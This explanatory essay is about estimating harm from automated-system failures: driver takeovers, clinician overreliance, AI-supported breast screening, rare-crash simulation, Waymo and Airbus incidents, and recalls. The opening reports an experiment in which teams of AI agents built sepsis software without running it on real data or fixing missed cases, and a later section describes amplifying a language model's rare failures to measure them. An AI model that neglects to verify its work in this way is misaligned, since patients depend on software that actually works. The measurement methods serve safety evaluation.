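Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, software built by teams of agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, that is about 16 more missed cases. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so a developer who tested teams only on that task would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

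To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Each agent had a module to write and tended to work only on that. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task. They accounted for much less of the gap on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably only part of the explanation.

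Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it. Leveson's account of accidents predicts roughly this result, because no agent in the ordinary teams was responsible for enforcing the safety constraint. However, all five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the experimenters had built the conflict between safety and cost into the task. Real teams of agents may also fail because of conflicts that nobody has noticed.

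### How quickly drivers take over

A driver can also expect a driver-assistance system to handle a task that the system leaves to the driver. Most evidence on how fast people can take back control comes from simulators, where researchers time how long drivers take to respond to a signal to take over.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of take-over time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives the overall average from that work as 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds. Take-over time is measured only until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which may come well before the car is under safe control. The times are also skewed, so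 a warning that suits the average driver leaves a substantial minority with too little time.

Zhang and colleagues found that people reacted faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. A car owner who has driven for months without an emergency has had no such practice, so experiments that repeat the takeover probably underestimate reaction times. Simulators can also overestimate them. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers that averaged only about 1.14 seconds, presumably because trained test drivers were watching the road.

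*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. The drivers were on real roads and usually decided for themselves when to intervene. Wang and Zhou excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For these cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of them, the shortest time to collision in the five seconds after the takeover was lower than the shortest in the five seconds before.

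Drivers had often begun to respond while the danger was still growing. When they braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. Taking over did not necessarily cause the danger, since people tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking, and brakes take time to work. But a system that hands over control at the last moment does not allow for this extra second or so. The dataset includes only takeovers, so it cannot show how often drivers failed to notice that they should intervene.

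### How attention declines

In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 people do three cockpit-like tasks at once, one of which was monitoring an automated system. Participants caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. In a follow-up experiment, people who had nothing to do except monitor caught nearly all the failures, so the misses came from dividing attention between a dependable machine and other work.

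Even people with a single task get worse at it over time. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked 22 young drivers to watch for dangerously placed vehicles during 40 minutes of simulated automated driving. The drivers detected about 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. The hazards were much more frequent than real automation failures, so a driver who waits months for a failure could do even worse.

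People supervising an automated car can crash even when they are watching the road. In a study from Volvo Cars, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of the participants crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have helped them, though it might have helped the Uber safety operator in Tempe.

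### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested the same weakness by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them a suggestion for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

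| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82 per cent | 46 per cent |

Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Only five of the 27 were experts, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

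Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a larger randomised study, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients described in short case histories. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by about 11 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw images with highlighting that explained the model's reasoning. The highlighting showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, but it did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

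These studies show that a clinician who has seen an AI system's answer is not an independent check on it, so multiplying the clinician's error rate by the system's would underestimate how often both are wrong. But participants received wrong advice far more often than they would from a good product, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. A radiologist with a real patient may be more careful than the participants were, or less careful after seeing many correct suggestions.

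### Why 100,000 participants may be too few

Trials in real patients avoid these doubts and measure the combined effect of software and staff. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, is one of the largest. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

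Screening with AI found 338 cancers, while standard screening found 262, and AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. In results published in January 2026, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. Some of those cancers had been missed at screening and others had grown quickly since. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of showing that AI did not make results noticeably worse.

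That is good evidence that AI-supported screening detects cancer at least as well, but it is not evidence about deaths. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 women die of breast cancer in the ten years after screening. Each half of the trial has about 53,000 women, so about 159 would die in the group screened without AI. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 143 would die in the other group. The difference between the groups typically varies by about 17 deaths by chance, so the trial would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of 16. A trial would need about a million women to have an 80 per cent chance.

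A rare software fault would be even harder to find this way. If it killed one woman in 50,000, the trial would include, on average, about one such death among 159 others from the same disease. An investigator might recognise it by going back to the scans, but comparing totals would not reveal it.

### How to simulate rare crashes

Simulation is cheaper than a trial, but a realistic simulator spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Engineers can get round this with importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations common and then corrects for having done so:

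1. Estimate from recorded traffic how often a dangerous situation occurs.
2. Run the simulator with that situation made far more frequent.
3. Give each simulated mile a weight, equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation.
4. Add up the weights of the miles that ended in a crash and divide by the number of miles simulated.

If another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and an automated car crashes in one of every 100 such cases and never otherwise, the automated car's true crash rate is one per million miles. The altered simulation below includes a dangerous cut-in every two miles.

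| | Ordinary simulation | Altered simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Miles simulated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected dangerous cut-ins | 1 | 5,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.01 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Expected weighted crashes | 0.01 | 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01 |
| Expected estimate | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |

Both simulations give the correct crash rate on average, but the ordinary one would produce no crashes in 99 runs out of 100, while the altered one would usually come within about 15 per cent of the true rate. The ordinary simulation would have to cover 50 million miles to produce 50 crashes.

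The estimate's accuracy depends on the probabilities in the first step. If dangerous cut-ins really happen once in 2,000 miles, the estimate is five times too low. The estimate can also be wrong if the car has a kind of crash that nobody made more common in the simulation. Suppose the car also crashes once in every two million ordinary miles for some unrelated reason, so the true total is 1.5 crashes per million miles. The altered simulation contains only 5,000 ordinary miles, so it will almost certainly miss this kind of crash, and the estimate will be about one per million. If the simulation did include one, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and would push the estimate above 200 per million.

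Real traffic has many vehicles, each making several choices a second, and the weight of a journey is the product of the weights of all those choices. Over a long journey, this product can become highly unstable. In 2023, Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan addressed this with a method they called dense reinforcement learning. They trained the surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously, using only the few moments that could affect whether a crash occurred. At all other times those vehicles drove normally, so their choices had a weight of 1. The researchers then put a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

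Later work has focused on whether the simulated traffic is realistic. In 2023, Yan and colleagues from the same research group published a simulator that learned from recorded traffic and reproduced real crash rates, crash types and near misses at particular locations. This makes the weights more believable where there are good recordings, but no weight can correct for what the simulator leaves out. For example, if simulated pedestrians crossed only at crosswalks, as Uber's software assumed, the simulator would never test a case like that of Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing away from a crosswalk.

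### Rare outputs from language models

Yang, Mittal and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it may give one dangerous answer to a question among thousands of safe ones. The researchers altered a model's internal settings until a chosen rare output became common. They then weighted each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

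The researchers tested more than 300 rare events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish separately. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings that were easiest to verify. On the smaller of the two models, 95 per cent of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. Both models were tiny by current standards because checking the estimates takes a lot of computing.

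In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) started from models given extra training to make a failure rare. In their main example, the failure was code that compared passwords in a way that could leak them. They reversed and exaggerated the effect of that training until failures were common, measured the failure rate there, and projected it back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. The method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 checked outputs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. When a failure could take several forms, weighting sometimes gave badly wrong estimates because the altered model did not produce all of them.

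Both methods estimate failures, not deaths. OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If each asked one question a week, and one answer in a billion were dangerously wrong, ChatGPT would give about one dangerous answer a month. To estimate deaths, an analyst would also need to know how many people act on a dangerous answer and how many of those die, and neither number can be found by sampling from the model.

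Developers also have to choose in advance the prompts and the failure they are testing for. They could use these methods to measure how often a chatbot suggests sodium bromide as a replacement for table salt, but only if someone had already thought to test for it.

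## How many people one failure can kill

Experiments and simulations estimate how often a system fails, but the death toll also depends on how many people each failure kills. An airliner crash can kill everyone on board. All 67 people aboard died when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. Investigators attributed the collision to a breakdown in separation, the design of the airspace and the limits of relying on pilots to see each other (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). None of these is a fault in automation, but an automation failure in flight could kill as many people.

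Fatal road crashes usually kill one person. The 13 fatal frontal crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation killed 14 people, so 12 killed one person each and one killed two. The average number of deaths per fatal crash was almost the same across all US roads in 2022, when about 39,200 fatal crashes killed about 42,500 people.

A faulty medical device can harm patients one at a time over months, in different places. The FDA lists seven deaths associated with Abbott's faulty glucose sensors. If the sensors caused those deaths, it is possible that no doctor saw more than one.

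An analyst therefore has to decide whether to count deaths per accident or per fault. Counting per fault combines the two 737 MAX crashes into one event with 346 deaths. A device fault with seven deaths looks like seven small events when counted per accident, even though one correction might have prevented them all.

### Frequency and severity curves

Safety analysts often plot how many accidents a year kill N or more people, for every value of N. They call the result an F-N curve, where F stands for frequency. The curve cannot rise as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 50 people also kills at least 10.

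From 2009 to 2025, four accidents killed passengers on US airlines operating under the federal rules for large carriers. A crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people in 2009. An engine failure in 2018 and a runway overrun in Alaska in 2019 each killed one person, and the Washington collision killed 67.

| Deaths (N) | Accidents that killed N or more | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.24 |
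| 2 to 50 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 51 to 67 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 68 or more | 0 | None recorded |

Adding the yearly rates for every N from 1 to 67 gives 7, the average number of deaths a year (119 deaths in 17 years). So the area under the curve is the expected number of deaths a year, and the curve's shape shows how many of those deaths come from large accidents. Here, two accidents account for 117 of the 119 deaths.

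US airlines fly many aircraft with more than 200 seats, so an accident larger than the last row shows is possible. By the zero-event rule, 17 years without one is consistent with a true rate of up to about one every six years.

Some regulators of hazardous industries set limits on these curves. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk from an industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants requires accidents that kill ten times as many people to be 100 times as rare. Supporters of such rules argue that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy public trust. Critics object that the rules give less weight to people who die alone. If applied to transport, the rules could favour cars over airliners, even though airliners are far safer per mile.

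### Why short records mislead

Suppose that a taxi fleet has an average of 100 fatal accidents a year, each killing one person, and an airline has an average of one, killing 100. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. If accidents follow a Poisson model and each kills the same number of people, then

Standard deviation of yearly deaths = deaths per accident × √(average accidents per year)

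| | Taxi fleet | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | Practically zero | 37 per cent |
| Chance of more than 150 deaths in a year | About 1 in a million | 26 per cent |
| Time needed to measure the death rate to within 20 per cent | About 1 year | About 96 years |

The taxi fleet's managers would know within a year whether a new braking system had halved the number of deaths. The airline's managers could work their whole careers without seeing enough crashes to tell whether a safety change had halved deaths, and after a good year they might credit a change that had done nothing. A regulator who ranked the two operators on one year's deaths would rate the airline as safer at least 37 per cent of the time.

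From 2010 to 2024, for example, the US accidents in the table killed two people, an average of 0.13 deaths a year. Including 2009 and 2025 raises the average to 7, more than 50 times as high, although the underlying risk may not have changed.

Yearly deaths from a fleet of automated cars will normally resemble the taxi fleet's, but a bad software update could cause a year more like the airline's worst years.

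### Speed and the Santa Monica collision

After a failure, the number of deaths depends largely on how fast any impact is, how many people are exposed, whether a fallback takes over and how quickly rescuers arrive.

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five cars queued at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it, coming out from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, but the area near its right headlight hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services.

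Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and estimates, using the company's model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary facts don't include an impact speed.

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives formulas for the risk of injury and death that can be used to estimate the effect of that difference. The formulas are based on 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian. The table combines their results with figures from IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024).

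| Impact speed (mph) | Risk of serious injury or death | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 per cent | Under 0.1 per cent |
| 14 | 9 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 20 | 18 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 35 | 67 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 50 | About 95 per cent | Over 80 per cent |

On these figures, slowing from 14 to 6 mph would mainly prevent serious injuries, because few adults die at either speed. Braking matters much more to survival at higher speeds. Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph, where about a third of adults would die. The braking changes Uber made afterwards might have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph, where the risk of death is about 2 per cent.

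The risks for a child are probably higher. Monfort and Mueller excluded pedestrians under 16 because a vehicle's height affects a shorter person differently. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues found from German crash data that children were more likely to be injured than young adults. The Waymo was also an SUV. *SUVs pose greater risk of death or serious injury to pedestrians* (2025) reports an analysis of more than 680,000 collisions, which found that a child hit by an SUV or light truck was 82 per cent more likely to die than one hit by a car.

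Researchers also disagree about the risk to adults. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a Canadian study, cites a meta-analysis's estimate of a 5 per cent risk of death at 30 km/h (19 mph), about six times what Monfort and Mueller's formula gives. Crash databases tend to include too many severe cases, and Monfort and Mueller's correction for this may explain part of the gap. Even on the higher estimate, the girl would very probably have survived an impact at 14 mph.

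Waymo's comparison concerns braking and appears to take the car's speed before braking as given. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks more broadly whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Braking distance rises with the square of speed. By a rough calculation from Waymo's figures, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same distance. A careful human driver might have chosen that speed, so the fair comparison may be with a driver who would not have hit her. NHTSA estimates that 3,067 vehicles used the same driving system, so its conclusions about caution near schools will apply well beyond this car.

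### One software fault in thousands of airliners

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive, reproduces the official account, which lists minor injuries to 22 of the 124 people on board.

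Here the autopilot stayed on and countered the movement, whereas nothing on the early 737 MAX automatically countered MCAS. But EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) warns that in the worst case the same fault could cause the elevators, which pitch the aircraft up or down, to move without being commanded and overload the aircraft's structure.

Airbus's analysis pointed to the elevator and aileron computer, which helps to control pitch and roll. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. EASA required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance site. The investigation continues, and EASA describes the computer's malfunction only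 as a possible contributing factor.

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the modification, according to Airbus. ch-aviation (2025) reported that the repair for newer aircraft essentially reversed a recent software update and took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered by the order might need the work, at three hours of labour each. The repairs were therefore a small burden compared with the possible loss of a full airliner. No deaths are known to have resulted from the fault.

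The aircraft shared a weakness, but they would not all have failed at once. Radiation corrupts individual pieces of data more or less at random, so even a strong solar storm would probably have caused failures in only some of the aircraft in flight. But the storm would have raised the risk for all of them at the same time, and an estimate based on months of low solar activity would have been too low.

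### When a whole fleet needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Confirmation requests rose sharply, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

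A modest overload can cause long delays. If remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 100 arrive, then after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. A confirmation rule that makes each car slightly safer on a normal day can therefore block streets when every car requests confirmation at once. Leveson describes this kind of unforeseen interaction.

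*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the same car may have stopped more than once. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, one of which delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

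Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text message in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Nobody is known to have died because of the stalled cars. The cars were hardly moving, so the main danger was to people elsewhere who needed help. A person in cardiac arrest rarely survives ten minutes without treatment, and the death certificate of someone who died waiting for an ambulance would probably not mention a robotaxi. San Francisco acknowledged in a filing to the state regulator that its records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency response.

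Waymo suspended its service that evening and later began updating its cars to recognise regional power cuts. The update should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, who research automated-vehicle safety, want operators of large fleets to meet extra permit conditions for such emergencies, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). The case for basing these conditions on fleet size is strong, because a few tow trucks can clear ten stalled cars, but several hundred can block the roads that the trucks need.

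### Time from first warning to fix

A fault that nobody has corrected goes on killing people at a rate that depends on how much they use the system:

Expected deaths after the first warning = deaths per hour of use × hours of use per day × days until the fix

Suppose 10,000 machines each run ten hours a day, and a fault kills one person per million machine-hours, or one every ten days. After the first warning, engineers take 60 days to recognise the fault and managers another 30 to decide what to do. Technicians then repair the machines at a steady pace over 60 days, so the average machine runs for another 30 days before its repair.

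| Stage | Average days of continued use | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the fault | 60 | 6 |
| Deciding what to do | 30 | 3 |
| Repairing the machines | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | 12 |

Stopping all the machines as soon as managers decide to act would prevent the last three deaths. Recognising the fault in ten days instead of 60 would prevent five. Groundings and recalls therefore save fewer lives when nobody has acted on the warning signs for months, as happened with the Therac-25. The stages can also differ in length. The second 737 MAX crash happened while airlines were still waiting for the new software.

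Recognizing the A320 problem and deciding how to respond took 29 days, and airlines finished most of the repairs about three days later. If the 6,000 potentially affected aircraft each flew eight hours a day, they flew about 1.4 million hours in total between the JetBlue incident and the emergency orders. Airlines could repair the fleet quickly partly because an older, proven version of the software was available.

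Software makes repairs faster, but a fix may not work. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had passed school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. The company said that it had fully installed the correction by 17 November, but NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that a fleet that receives such patches "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked, in an inquiry that covers 2,895 vehicles.

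The later incidents suggest that the correction was incomplete, but they do not show that it had no effect, because Waymo's fleet grew and the period after the fix was probably longer than the period before it. Riggs also thought that some of the earlier cases were more complicated than the reports implied. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Estimates of deaths should still treat the fault as uncorrected until road data show that the violations have stopped, whatever date the company gives for the update.

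Regulators have to weigh the benefits of grounding a fleet against what people would do instead. Waymo's published figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have over the same miles. If people would otherwise drive those miles themselves, grounding the whole fleet would reduce injury crashes only if the fault added more than about 3.1 per million miles. A narrower restriction can preserve more of the benefit. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). For a fault like that, an operator could keep its cars off roads with construction work until the correction was ready and let them drive elsewhere.
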